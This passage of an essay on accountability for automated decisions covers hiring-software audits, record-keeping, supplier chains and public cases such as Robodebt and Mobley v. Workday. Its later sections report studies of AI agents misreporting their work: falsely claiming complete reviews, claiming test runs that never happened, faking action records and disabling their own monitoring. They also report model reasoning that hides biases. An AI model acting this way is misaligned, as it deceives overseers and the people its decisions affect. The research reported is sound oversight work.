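In the hiring case, the regulator could take 400 past applications that had no employment gap and scored at least 60, add a three-year gap to each, and run them through the software again. Suppose 90 of them, or 22.5%, now score below 60 (the numbers are invented). If 30% of women and 10% of men have such a gap, about 7% of otherwise successful women and about 2% of otherwise successful men would lose their place because of it. This test measures the effect of the gap, which New York's published hiring audits cannot do, and the regulator does not have to choose a reference case or trust the vendor's charts.

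| What the regulator receives | What it can do | How it can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations only | Look for contradictions between letters | The company chooses the method, the reference group and the model |
| Permission to submit test cases | Change one input at a time and compare groups | The company may run the tests on a different version |
| The model, code and training data | Check how the company produced its explanations, and retrain the model with other settings | The work takes time and skill, and experts may disagree about which settings were reasonable |

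Bordt and colleagues go a little too far when they call explanations useless to someone who can submit test cases. With 50 inputs, a regulator may not know where to start, and an explanation can suggest what to test. A definite claim is also easy to check. If the vendor says that the applicant would have scored 63 without the gap, the regulator can submit her application without it and see whether the score is 63. Any other score would show that the explanation was false, although a score of 63 would not prove that the gap was the only problem, because the vendor might have picked this counterfactual from a hundred others.

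Direct testing also has limits. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know exactly which legal requirements a regulator can check by submitting cases. Like an explanation of the score, a test doesn't show what the vendor and the employer knew. The test also has to use the version that scored the applicant, and whether that version still exists depends on the vendor's records.

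Many regulators lack the staff for such tests. *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring* (Bauer, Franke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that accredited intermediaries do the work for lenders and supervisors. An intermediary would examine the model in a secure environment to protect the lender's trade secrets. It would then write one report for the customer, with reasons and realistic counterfactuals, and another for the supervisor, with measures of fairness and of how stable the explanations are. Both reports would follow a standard format, which would give lenders less opportunity to pick a convenient method.

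Nobody has tested this proposal, and the intermediary could become dependent on the companies that pay it. Bauer and colleagues would bar an intermediary from certifying systems for clients it also advises on model design, and would more closely check any that earned most of its fees from a few large clients. Even so, an intermediary that often reported problems might struggle to find clients unless the regulator, rather than the lender, chose the intermediary.

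## Reconstructing decisions from records, suppliers and AI agents

An investigator could prove that the hiring software takes 22 points off for a three-year gap in employment and still not know who should answer for it. No analysis of the model shows who chose the vendor, set the pass mark at 60 or supplied the training data, or whether the HR manager read anything before she approved the rejection. The investigator has to get this from records or from what people remember.

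| Question | Record that would answer it | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Which software scored her? | Model version and dates of updates | Vendor |
| What did it know about her? | Her application, and the data the software extracted from it | Employer has the application, vendor may have the extracted data |
| What did it produce? | The score and any explanation shown with it | Employer and vendor |
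| Why did 41 mean rejection? | The threshold that day, and the email or minutes in which someone chose it | Employer |
| What did the manager do? | What she saw, when she opened the file and what she clicked | Employer, or the vendor if she worked in its software |
| Where did the penalty for gaps come from? | Description of the training data and the developers' choices | Vendor or its data supplier |
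| Who had promised or warned about what? | Contract, instructions, test results and correspondence | Employer and vendor, though the vendor may have kept its tests to itself |

No single organisation holds all the records in the table. The records are also more useful together. For example, the manager's approval means something very different if her screen didn't show the reason for the score.

### The case for reviewable records

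In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue that organisations should prepare for such investigations by deciding in advance what to record. Their model is English administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions. It imposes no general duty to give reasons, so judges look mainly at the process. They generally ask whether the official considered all the relevant information, ignored everything irrelevant and made the decision herself, rather than whether she reached the right answer.

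Cobbe and colleagues would take the same approach to automated decisions in private companies, though they would not hold companies to the legal standards for public bodies. They want records from four stages:

- **commissioning:** why the organisation wanted the system, what risks it considered and how it chose a supplier;
- **model building:** where the data came from, what the developers decided and how they tested the model;
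- **decision-making:** what went in and came out, what the staff did and what happened to the person afterwards;
- **investigation:** what auditors found, what the organisation disclosed and what it changed.

They insist on records of what actually happens, because practice often differs from written procedure. For example, a manual that tells managers to read every file isn't evidence that a particular manager read a particular file.

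The same paper warns against recording everything. Investigators may have more material than they can review, storage is expensive, and a detailed file on every applicant is dangerous if it leaks. Incomplete records can also lead investigators to blame the wrong party. If the employer logs every click its manager makes while the vendor keeps no history of its updates, they will probably blame the manager.

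The paper proposes a framework and does not test whether organisations with such records correct more mistakes. But it points out, as research on explanations tends not to, that many of the facts needed to assign responsibility are ordinary, such as who signed a contract, and that an employer can record them without understanding how the model works.

### How suppliers complicate the search for bias

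The hiring case has so far involved one vendor, but real hiring software often combines products from several. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, examined how this affects accountability. They searched three databases for research on AI hiring, bias and accountability, and analysed the EU's AI Act, New York City's Local Law 144 and Colorado's AI Act. They did not interview anyone or test any software, so they can explain how problems arise but not how often.

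Their main argument about bias is that components which look fair separately can discriminate together. In the simplest version, small differences accumulate. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and three filters process their applications in turn (the numbers are invented):

| Filter | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor's program extracts data from CVs and drops those it can't read | 800 of 1,000 | 720 of 1,000 | 0.90 |
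| Another vendor's program ranks the rest and drops those it ranks lowest | 400 of 800 | 324 of 720 | 0.90 |
| The employer applies its own threshold | 200 of 400 | 144 of 324 | 0.89 |
| **Whole process** | **200 of 1,000** | **144 of 1,000** | **0.72** |

Each filter passes the four-fifths rule, but the whole process fails it. An auditor who tested only one vendor's product would find no selection-rate ratio below 0.8.

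Components can also interact in ways that testing each one separately would not reveal. Suppose the program that reads CVs extracts employment dates perfectly but drops the words "career break to raise a child". The vendor of the ranking program tested it on applications that included such reasons, and it treated those gaps leniently. Once an employer connects the two programs, every gap looks unexplained and mothers lose points, even though both products passed their vendors' tests.

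Sharma and Molamohammadi call this "evaluation convolution". They call the next problem "attribution convolution". Somebody has detected discrimination, but nobody can tell which component or decision caused it because each company sees only its own part. The company with the legal duty to fix the discrimination may also be unable to do so. The employer can't retrain the ranking program, and the vendor can't change the employer's threshold.

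According to the paper, none of the three laws handles this well. New York's law puts duties only on employers, and vendors can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. The AI Act and Colorado's law give duties to both, but assign them to each company separately, although the discrimination may come from what the companies do in combination.

Sharma and Molamohammadi go further, claiming that nobody could see enough to audit the combined system even if all the companies cooperated fully. This seems too strong. Cooperating companies could send the same made-up applications through the whole process and compare the results for men and women. They could then change one component at a time, for instance by typing in the reason for a career break that the CV reader had dropped. If the score rose, they would have found the cause. The bigger obstacle is that vendors often have no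 duty to cooperate and have good commercial reasons not to.

An employer has the most influence over a vendor's obligations before it signs the contract. The paper recommends that contracts specify who corrects which kind of bias, how quickly and at whose expense. It also recommends that employers log their thresholds and any manual overrides, vendors log their updates, and both log which version was in use for each decision. These recommendations are sensible, but a small employer may have little power to negotiate with a large vendor.

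### Owing an explanation without holding the evidence

In November, the privacy professionals' association IAPP published *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026). It argues that EU law is getting better at settling which organisation has the legal duty, but that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so.

Companies typically connect their own software to an AI service that another company runs. According to Jankov and Piernot, these connections often log the service's inputs and outputs, but often omit the model version, the prompt (the instructions given to the model), the retrieved documents, the configuration, the thresholds and any later processing of the output. The supplier may also update or replace the model, so a system that a company tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. The article gives no figures,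 so it is unclear how many companies have this problem.

In the hiring case, the applicant might ask for an explanation four months after her rejection. The employer runs her application through the software again, and this time she scores 58. The vendor may have changed the model, the employer may have changed a setting, or the program that reads CVs may have extracted her dates differently. Without version records, the employer cannot tell which of these happened, and any explanation it computes now will be for the new score. Its letter to her could therefore give the wrong reason for her rejection, even if it describes the current model accurately.

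A supplier can also block the explanation. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who asked how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies and did not get the information, because a third party owned the system and protected its intellectual property. People in the EU are in a better position after the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, since a regulator or court can examine alleged trade secrets. But they can only examine records that still exist. The AI Act's postponed logging duties will require employers to keep logs for at least six months, whereas CK's dispute lasted more than five years.

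### What record-keeping does to an organisation

Records also affect the people whose work they describe. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) builds on an idea from the 1990s, that organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. The term refers to the changes and side effects that occur when organisations do this to keep records for accountability.

The researchers surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who managed, built or used algorithmic systems at work. The systems served many purposes, including hiring, purchasing and logistics. The researchers recruited respondents through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and most respondents had no more than five years' experience in their role.

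| What respondents reported about their organisation | Number out of 100 |
|---|---|
| It automatically records information about its system | 87 |
| It uses records to monitor or improve the system's performance | 74 |
| It uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47 |
| It keeps records to comply with laws and regulations | 31 |
| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58 |
| Employees tried to evade record-keeping or pushed back against it | 23 |
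| Outside organisations had queried or challenged its records | 11 |

Of the 58 who reported changes in their organisation, 50 considered them positive. Some respondents mentioned better compliance and efficiency, and one said employees had become more serious about documenting what was relevant.

Others described harm to employees, some of whom became less active in their work or "depressed and less focused", and one respondent wrote of an "Orwellian feeling". More organisations used their records to monitor staff than to comply with the law. Sixteen respondents said their organisation had to record information it would prefer not to, and the same number had found problems in the records, such as missing details or too much irrelevant information.

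Employees also learned to produce records that looked good. One respondent reported that people had made mass changes to information to meet their performance targets, then reversed them after the audit. An auditor who relied on those records would have concluded that the organisation was well run. Similarly, in offices that track attendance, some employees swipe their entry card and soon leave, a habit known as "coffee badging". Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours.

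The survey relies on people's accounts of their own workplaces, and its Prolific sample doesn't represent all organisations. Chappidi and colleagues also had no comparison group of organisations without such records. The numbers are therefore better evidence that evasion and staff monitoring occur than of how common they are. Another limit is that only 11 organisations had faced outside queries. In most of the workplaces surveyed, the records had apparently served managers and engineers, and no regulator, client or other outsider had yet questioned them.

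The findings weaken the case for reviewable records but don't defeat it. The most important record for judging the HR manager's part in the rejection is the log of what she looked at and for how long, which is also the most intrusive record in the table. If her employer sets a target of four minutes per file, she can meet it by leaving each file open without reading it. The record will then show careful review where there was none, which is worse for the applicant than having no record. Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that restrict the use of such records to monitor workers. An employer could, for example, open the log of a manager's clicks only when somebody has challenged a decision.

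Privacy creates a similar conflict over applicants' data. Chappidi and colleagues cite a British police force's face recognition system that deleted the images of people it had not recognised. The deletion protected those people's privacy but hindered attempts to check whether the system was fair. An employer that promptly deletes rejected applications also protects the applicants' privacy, but it destroys the evidence of whether its software rejected too many women. The employer could reduce the conflict by keeping the full records of a random sample of applicants and deleting the rest after the deadline for complaints, although the sample might be too small to reveal discrimination against a small group.

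### When a language model writes its own explanation

Scoring software usually needs a separate method to produce an explanation, but a language model can write one in the same reply as its recommendation. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text is another output of the model and may omit what influenced the result, so it is not a reliable record of how the model reached its decision.

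Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested this with seven language models from 2025 and a task close to the hiring case. Each model read a CV and a description of a software engineering job and decided whether to interview the candidate. The researchers had 1,336 such pairs of CVs and job descriptions. Their method works in four steps:

1. A language model looks at a few applications and suggests characteristics that might affect the decision.
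2. It writes two versions of each application that differ only in one characteristic, such as a name that suggests a man or a woman.
3. The researchers count how often the decision changes in each direction. If the characteristic has no effect, changes in both directions should be about equally common.
4. Another model checks whether the written reasoning gives the characteristic as a reason in the cases where the decision changed.

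The researchers reported a hidden bias if the difference was statistically significant and the reasoning cited the characteristic in no more than 30% of those cases. In the hiring task, five of the seven models had a hidden bias in favour of women, and five had one in favour of candidates whose names or affiliations suggested they were Black. The effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points, so a model that read 1,000 CVs would select roughly 30 to 50 more people if all the names suggested the favoured group instead of the other. Its reasons would mostly not mention the characteristic.

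In one loan application, the researchers changed only a single sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one version, citing the applicant's debts relative to income. It approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Either explanation would seem reasonable to a reader who saw only that one.

These findings would not directly help the rejected applicant, because the models favoured women and the study didn't test employment gaps. The direction of the bias may also partly reflect other differences between the applications. But the method seems accurate. When the researchers instructed a model to apply a bias and hide it, the method detected the bias in 85% of cases, and it never mistook an openly stated bias for a hidden one. It can still miss proxies. If a model wrote about "commitment" whenever a CV suggested motherhood, the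 method might not recognise this as a reference to sex.

Omission was more common in some models than in others. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic characteristics far more often than the other models, sometimes to state that they were irrelevant. Models' accounts therefore vary in completeness, and a reader can't tell how complete one is without running the paired tests.

An employer that stored a model's private reasoning as well as its visible answers would preserve more evidence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a 2026 study of 12 reasoning models, gave the models questions with misleading hints and examined 10,506 cases in which the model chose the answer the hint suggested. The private reasoning and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of these cases, and the rate ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. But the private reasoning is incomplete too. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*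 (2026) cites earlier research in which reasoning models disclosed their use of a hint less than 20% of the time.

Both results come from planted hints, which are easier to study than the many things that might influence a judgement about a CV. They are good reasons to store a model's reasoning as a lead for investigators, but not to accept it as proof of what caused a score.

### Agents' reports of their own work

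AI agents add a more basic problem, because their reports can be wrong about what they did as well as why. Suppose the employer asks an agent to read 300 applications and list the best 20. The agent returns a list and says it reviewed every application. If it never opened the applicant's file, that is why she isn't on the list, and an explanation based on her weaknesses would be false.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents overstate what they have read. The researchers gave agents based on 12 models five tasks that required reviewing a set of files, such as checking a company's billing software for security problems. All the files fitted within the amount of text each model could handle at once. The researchers then compared each agent's final report with the automatic log of what it had opened.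 They leniently counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the log.

In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. Among the reports on these incomplete reviews, 52.8% stated that the review was complete, 27.5% did not mention the unread files, and about one in five disclosed them. Counting both false statements and omissions, reports were misleading in more than half of all runs. More capable models were no more likely to report incomplete reviews accurately.

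The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that left files unread missed more of them. Agents that opened every file missed 32.4% of the defects, compared with 58.2% for agents that falsely claimed a complete review. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8%, but their users at least knew that somebody needed to check the remaining files.

Agents can also delegate parts of a task to other agents. In a further experiment with six of the models, requiring them to delegate led to more complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, the report omitted this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. An employer could have the same difficulty with a chain of agents as with a chain of vendors, because the agent or vendor that reports the result may not have done the work.

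These rates don't apply to every task. Smyth and colleagues made the five tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the problem, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing one company's models. An agent that reads ten short CVs might do much better. The study does establish that an agent's confident final report is weak evidence of a complete review, even when nothing prevented the agent from finishing.

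#### What reports leave out in ordinary use

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which software developers used coding agents for real work. The logs recorded 355,942 actions. On average, an agent's final report referred to about one action in eleven. The researchers also gave a language model only the report and asked it to reconstruct what kinds of actions the agent had taken. It scored 0.20 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect.

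A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. Some omission is unavoidable, and even desirable in a summary. It is more troubling that the further an agent departed from its original plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the actions in the log. The report may therefore be least reliable in the unusual cases that most need investigating.

The examples the researchers checked by hand include a report that all tests had passed, although the log contained no test run, and a report of uploading changes that the agent had not uploaded. The researchers can't tell how common such false claims are, because the language model they used to check claims against the logs agreed too poorly with their own judgments for them to draw any conclusion. The model accepted too many of the agents' claims, which is also a warning to any employer that plans to have one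 AI system verify another's report.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures reported by users, found that 10.3% of the reports described an agent misstating what it had done. This is a share of reported failures, not of all tasks, so it doesn't show how often agents misstate their actions. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had falsely denied taking an action, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

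### Which facts need independent logs

An investigator should not have to depend on an account from the person, company or agent whose conduct is in question. For the following facts, somebody else's system can usually write the record at the time:

| Fact | Account that is not enough | Independent record |
|---|---|---|
| Which applications an agent opened | Its final report | File accesses logged by the system that stores the applications |
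| Which rejections it sent | Its final report | The employer's email log |
| Which model, prompt and settings produced a score | The vendor's current documentation | A version number and settings saved with each score, and a stored copy of that version |
| Which threshold applied | The employer's written policy | The setting saved with each decision |
| What the manager saw and did | Her memory or the training manual | The screen contents and the time of each action |

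An automatic log can't show why the employer chose 60, so the employer needs to record the reason in a dated document that names the person who decided. The log also can't show whether the employment gap caused the low score. To find that out, an investigator has to run the application with and without the gap, using the system version identified in the log.

A log's reliability also depends on how well it is protected against changes. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which agents tried to cheat on a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs that the agents had faked records of their actions. Agents should therefore not have permission to write to the log that investigators will use.

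People can tamper with logs too, as the employees who changed their figures before an audit did. To make tampering detectable, the employer could compute a hash of the log every day and deposit it with an outside body. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the log, so the outside body could later confirm whether the employer had rewritten it, but would learn nothing about the applicants. A hash can't show that an entry was true when someone made it. If a manager left a file open without reading it, the log would still make it appear that she had read it.

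## Establishing responsibility in real cases

A complete log helps a rejected job applicant only if somebody can make the employer hand it over and answer for what it contains. Four public disputes show what this can require. In two of them, the Australian and Dutch governments wrongly demanded money back from people on benefits. In the third, the US state of Arkansas cut disabled people's home care. In the fourth, which is still before a court, job applicants are suing Workday, a company that sells hiring software.

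These disputes are far from a random sample. They became public because they were large and somebody kept pursuing them. A mistake that an office corrects within a week because of a clear letter does not lead to a royal commission. The four cases can therefore show how people established responsibility after an organisation had resisted, but not how much harm better explanations would have prevented.

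### Robodebt: a simple rule with no legal basis

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, used income averaging to look for people it had overpaid, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Its program took a person's yearly income from the tax office, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly earnings that person had reported to Centrelink.

Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income while she was on them. The program would average her A$13,000 over the whole year and flag A$500 a fortnight as unreported income during her time on benefits. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified rule), she would appear to owe A$200 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$2,600 in all, even though she owed nothing.

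She then had to prove the program wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Centrelink wrote to ask about a difference in her income but did not clearly explain the averaging. A recipient quoted by The New Daily (2024) "couldn't understand why I had a debt" and felt accused of welfare fraud.

This system was simple enough to explain with one sentence and a calculator, so nobody needed a feature attribution. In 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals began to rule that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and Centrelink kept sending letters to everyone else. This is the last of Stewart's five failures, in which a person wins but the organisation corrects nothing.

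The scheme ended after Deanna Amato, a recipient, took her case to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was invalid. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement for other recipients in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

#### Who knew that it was unlawful

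The court cases established that the debts were invalid, but not who was responsible for them. Establishing responsibility took a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to produce documents and answer questions. Its 2023 report found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law. The proposal still went to Cabinet without a warning that the law would have to change. Even an accurate explanation of an individual debt would not have revealed this.

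The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* recounts that the NACC began investigating only after a former High Court judge, Geoffrey Nettle, had reconsidered the referrals. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, investigators questioned more than 40 witnesses and concluded that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. They found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during its 2017 investigation of the scheme.

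The finding about Wilson is a warning to anyone designing an explanation requirement that officials can influence an independent forum's conclusions by giving it a misleading account. The Ombudsman opened its investigation more than two years before the scheme ended, but it relied heavily on what the departments chose to provide.

The NACC did not refer either official for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions made during the investigation could not be used in criminal proceedings. Investigators often face this trade-off, because they are more likely to learn what happened if they can force people to answer, but the law may then prevent those answers from being used against the people who gave them in a criminal trial.

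Two forums with similar evidence also reached different conclusions about Scott Morrison, the minister responsible for the proposal in 2015 and later prime minister. The Royal Commission referred him over allowing Cabinet to be misled, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret Robodebt scandal report made public*. The NACC found that he had not been corrupt and, according to AAP's *Grossly disappointing robodebt victim's despair*, attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to departmental shortcomings. The findings conflict less than they appear to, because a minister can ask too few questions without being corrupt.

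Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* notes that the Australian Public Service Commission also received 16 referrals. In 2024 the agency reported that 12 people had breached the public service's code of conduct, but it could not sanction those who had already left. The largest consequence was financial and fell on taxpayers. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million after their lawyers used evidence from the Royal Commission to reopen the settlement. The compelled documents therefore directly helped the people harmed, although they came too late to prevent any of the debts.

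### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay their childcare benefits. Under its interpretation of the law, a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit, even if only a small amount was missing. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government has since recognised around 40,000 parents as victims.

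A machine-learning system was part of the problem. From 2013, the tax authority used a "risk classification model", which learned from past applications to score new ones on how likely they were to contain errors. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications. The human rights organisation Amnesty International reports in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these staff received no information about why an application had scored highly, which put them in much the same position as the HR manager who sees only the number 41.

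Parents did not know about the score, and those who asked for their files received pages that officials had blacked out. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority, which had the power to inspect the tax authority's systems, established that one of the model's indicators until October 2018 had been whether an applicant held Dutch nationality. The regulator concluded that this was discriminatory and unlawful. It also found that the tax authority had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it should have deleted years earlier, and had used nationality in searches for organised fraud.

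An explanation might have revealed this fault quickly, because nationality was an explicit input rather than hidden behind a proxy. A reviewer who saw "not Dutch: higher risk" might have noticed the bias, but might also have accepted it, as some participants in Goyal and colleagues' lending experiment did.

But even a perfect explanation of the model would have left much of the harm unexplained. The model was used only to select whom to check. The ruinous demands for repayment came from the all-or-nothing rule, which officials applied and the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019. Some of the best-known victims came to the authority's attention through their childcare agency rather than the model. Investigators suspected the agency and stopped its customers' benefits.

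#### Who answered for it

Lawyers for the parents, journalists and a few members of parliament worked out what had happened over several years. A parliamentary committee then questioned ministers and officials under oath. One witness, the tax authority lawyer Sandra Palmen, had warned in an internal memo in March 2017 that the authority had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them. The authority did not act on her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

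The committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", December 2020), blamed ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the courts. This was probably accurate, since parliament had passed a harsh law, officials had applied it harshly and judges had approved. It also illustrates the problem of many hands, because a finding against four institutions does not single out anyone for punishment.

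The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, a rare response to an administrative failure. The political consequences were limited, as an election was due two months later, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte won it and stayed in office. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, partly because the tax authority has immunity as part of the state. The Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 over the nationality data and €3.7 million in 2022 over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The fines formally established fault, but in effect one part of the state was paying another. The €30,000 that the government promised each recognised victim helped the parents more, though many waited years for a decision.

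### Arkansas: an algorithm that lost track of diabetes

In Arkansas, people with disabilities can receive state-funded help at home with washing, eating and getting out of bed. Until 2016, nurses assessed them and used their judgement to set the number of hours. The Department of Human Services then handed this decision to an algorithm. Colin Lecher reports in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (The Verge, 2018) that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been receiving 56 hours of help a week. After a nurse visited and entered Dobbs's answers to a long questionnaire, the algorithm reduced this to 32.

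Dobbs knew that a computer had made the decision, because the nurse told her the result on the spot, but she could not find out why. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, also heard from his clients that their nurses had told them, "It's not me; it's the computer." A federal judge found in 2016 that the state's letters did not adequately explain the cuts. The letters stated how many hours people would get, which gave recipients nothing specific to dispute.

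Researchers had designed the algorithm, and it did not learn from data. It sorted people into groups by applying fixed rules to about 60 of the answers. In some places, a person who scored three instead of four on one question could lose dozens of hours a month. Anyone with the rules and the answers could have repeated the calculation by hand. The system was opaque only because almost nobody who dealt with it had the rules or understood them.

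The lawsuits changed this. De Liban obtained the rules, questioned officials about them in court and drew on the knowledge of Brant Fries, a professor who had helped design the algorithm. This work showed that the system the department had been defending did not follow its own design. The software company had installed a version that did not account for diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people, most of whom received too few hours.

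A state judge struck down the new system in May 2018 because the department had not given the public proper notice before adopting it. De Liban could in principle have won on that ground without finding the missing diabetes code. When the department tried to bring the algorithm back with an emergency rule, the same judge blocked that too.

Inspecting the system mattered because it revealed specific errors that the state could correct for people who had never sued. The errors also undermined the state's argument that an objective tool had merely replaced inconsistent nurses. But the inspection could not restore anyone's hours without a judge who could give the department orders.

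The consequences for individuals were limited. The state moved to a different method in 2019. In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), a federal appeals court allowed recipients to pursue a claim for damages against officials over the inadequate letters. Some officials could therefore still be held personally liable for failing to explain the cuts, which is unusual. Recipients did not have to sue the software company, which made the coding errors, to stop the cuts.

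Of these cases, Arkansas provides the best evidence that explanations could have helped. If each letter had listed the conditions the software counted, a person with diabetes or her nurse might have noticed immediately that diabetes was missing. Nobody can know how many people would have noticed, or whether the department would have listened to them.

### *Mobley v. Workday*: can a vendor answer for a rejection?

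Derek Mobley's dispute is with a software company, while the other three are with governments, which citizens can at least identify. Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley is Black, is over 40 and has anxiety and depression. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

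Workday replied that employment discrimination law did not cover it because it was only a supplier. According to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, the court tested this argument by asking whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a service that rejected all graduates of historically Black colleges. If Workday were right, the employer could say that it hadn't known and the vendor could say that it hadn't hired anyone, so no one would be liable for an obviously discriminatory product.

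In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* summarises her reasoning. Federal law prohibits discrimination by employers' agents as well as by employers, so a company cannot escape liability by delegating a traditional function such as hiring, and the agent can be liable too. Lin rejected the separate argument that Workday was an employment agency.

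This ruling matters to every vendor of hiring software, but it did not find Workday liable. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy. Mobley still has to prove that Workday's tools played a part in the decisions and disadvantaged protected groups.

#### From one applicant to millions

On 16 May 2025, Lin let the age claims go forward as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could choose to join. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) calls this conditional certification, meaning that the court can reverse it once there is more evidence. More than 15,000 people have joined.

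An amended complaint from March 2026 closely resembles the hiring case. The plaintiffs alleged that Workday's tools used data such as employment gaps and medical leave, which could reveal a disability (HR Dive, 2026). A gap could therefore count against someone who had been ill, just as it counts against a mother. In June, Lin also allowed claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. In July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that applicants can sue over a tool's effect on older people, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page.

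The lawsuit has given the plaintiffs the right to demand Workday's internal documents, which they could never have obtained by asking, but they have not always used it well. In an *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Lin criticised their lawyers for doing little for months. Workday had given them a list of its customers in October 2025, but by mid-January they had not demanded evidence from any of them. They had apparently not downloaded whole volumes of documents until long after Workday sent them, yet they were complaining that they still had not received Workday's bias audits. A legal right to evidence helps people much less when their lawyers lack the time, money or diligence to use it.

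In September, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify broader classes, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that its customers choose which features to switch on and how to configure them, and that their recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says that the three disputed features came from two companies and were trained on different data.

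If that description is right, it is a serious objection to treating millions of rejections as one dispute, because a tool may have decided the outcome at one employer while recruiters at another ignored it.

Workday also argues that there is "no evidence" that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the age claim. The applicants never had the records that would show whether the features did. New York's Local Law 144 requires some employers to announce that they use such a tool, but most of these people applied in places without a similar rule. They are therefore struggling to prove that the features scored them, which a line in their rejection emails could have confirmed or ruled out.

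There is little evidence about causation so far. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on whether the tools had caused the rejections. It also says applicants reported the same results, rejection or no reply, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

That last comparison proves little. In a hypothetical example, employers without the tool reject 95 of every 100 applicants, and those with it reject 97. Almost everyone in both groups would report a rejection, even though the tool had cut an applicant's chance of progressing from 5% to 3%. To detect this, the plaintiffs would need to know the success rates for many applicants and which applicants were over 40.

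The hearing on both of Workday's motions is due on 9 March 2027. As of December 2026, no court has found that Workday's tools discriminated or that Workday must pay anyone. The case has shown that rejected applicants can make a vendor defend itself in court and hand over documents, though most cannot expect to get that far.

### What exposed the faults

| | Robodebt | Dutch benefits | Arkansas | Workday |
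|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Type of system** | Simple arithmetic | Learned risk score, with a harsh repayment rule | Fixed rules written by researchers | Tools trained on data, with settings chosen by employers |
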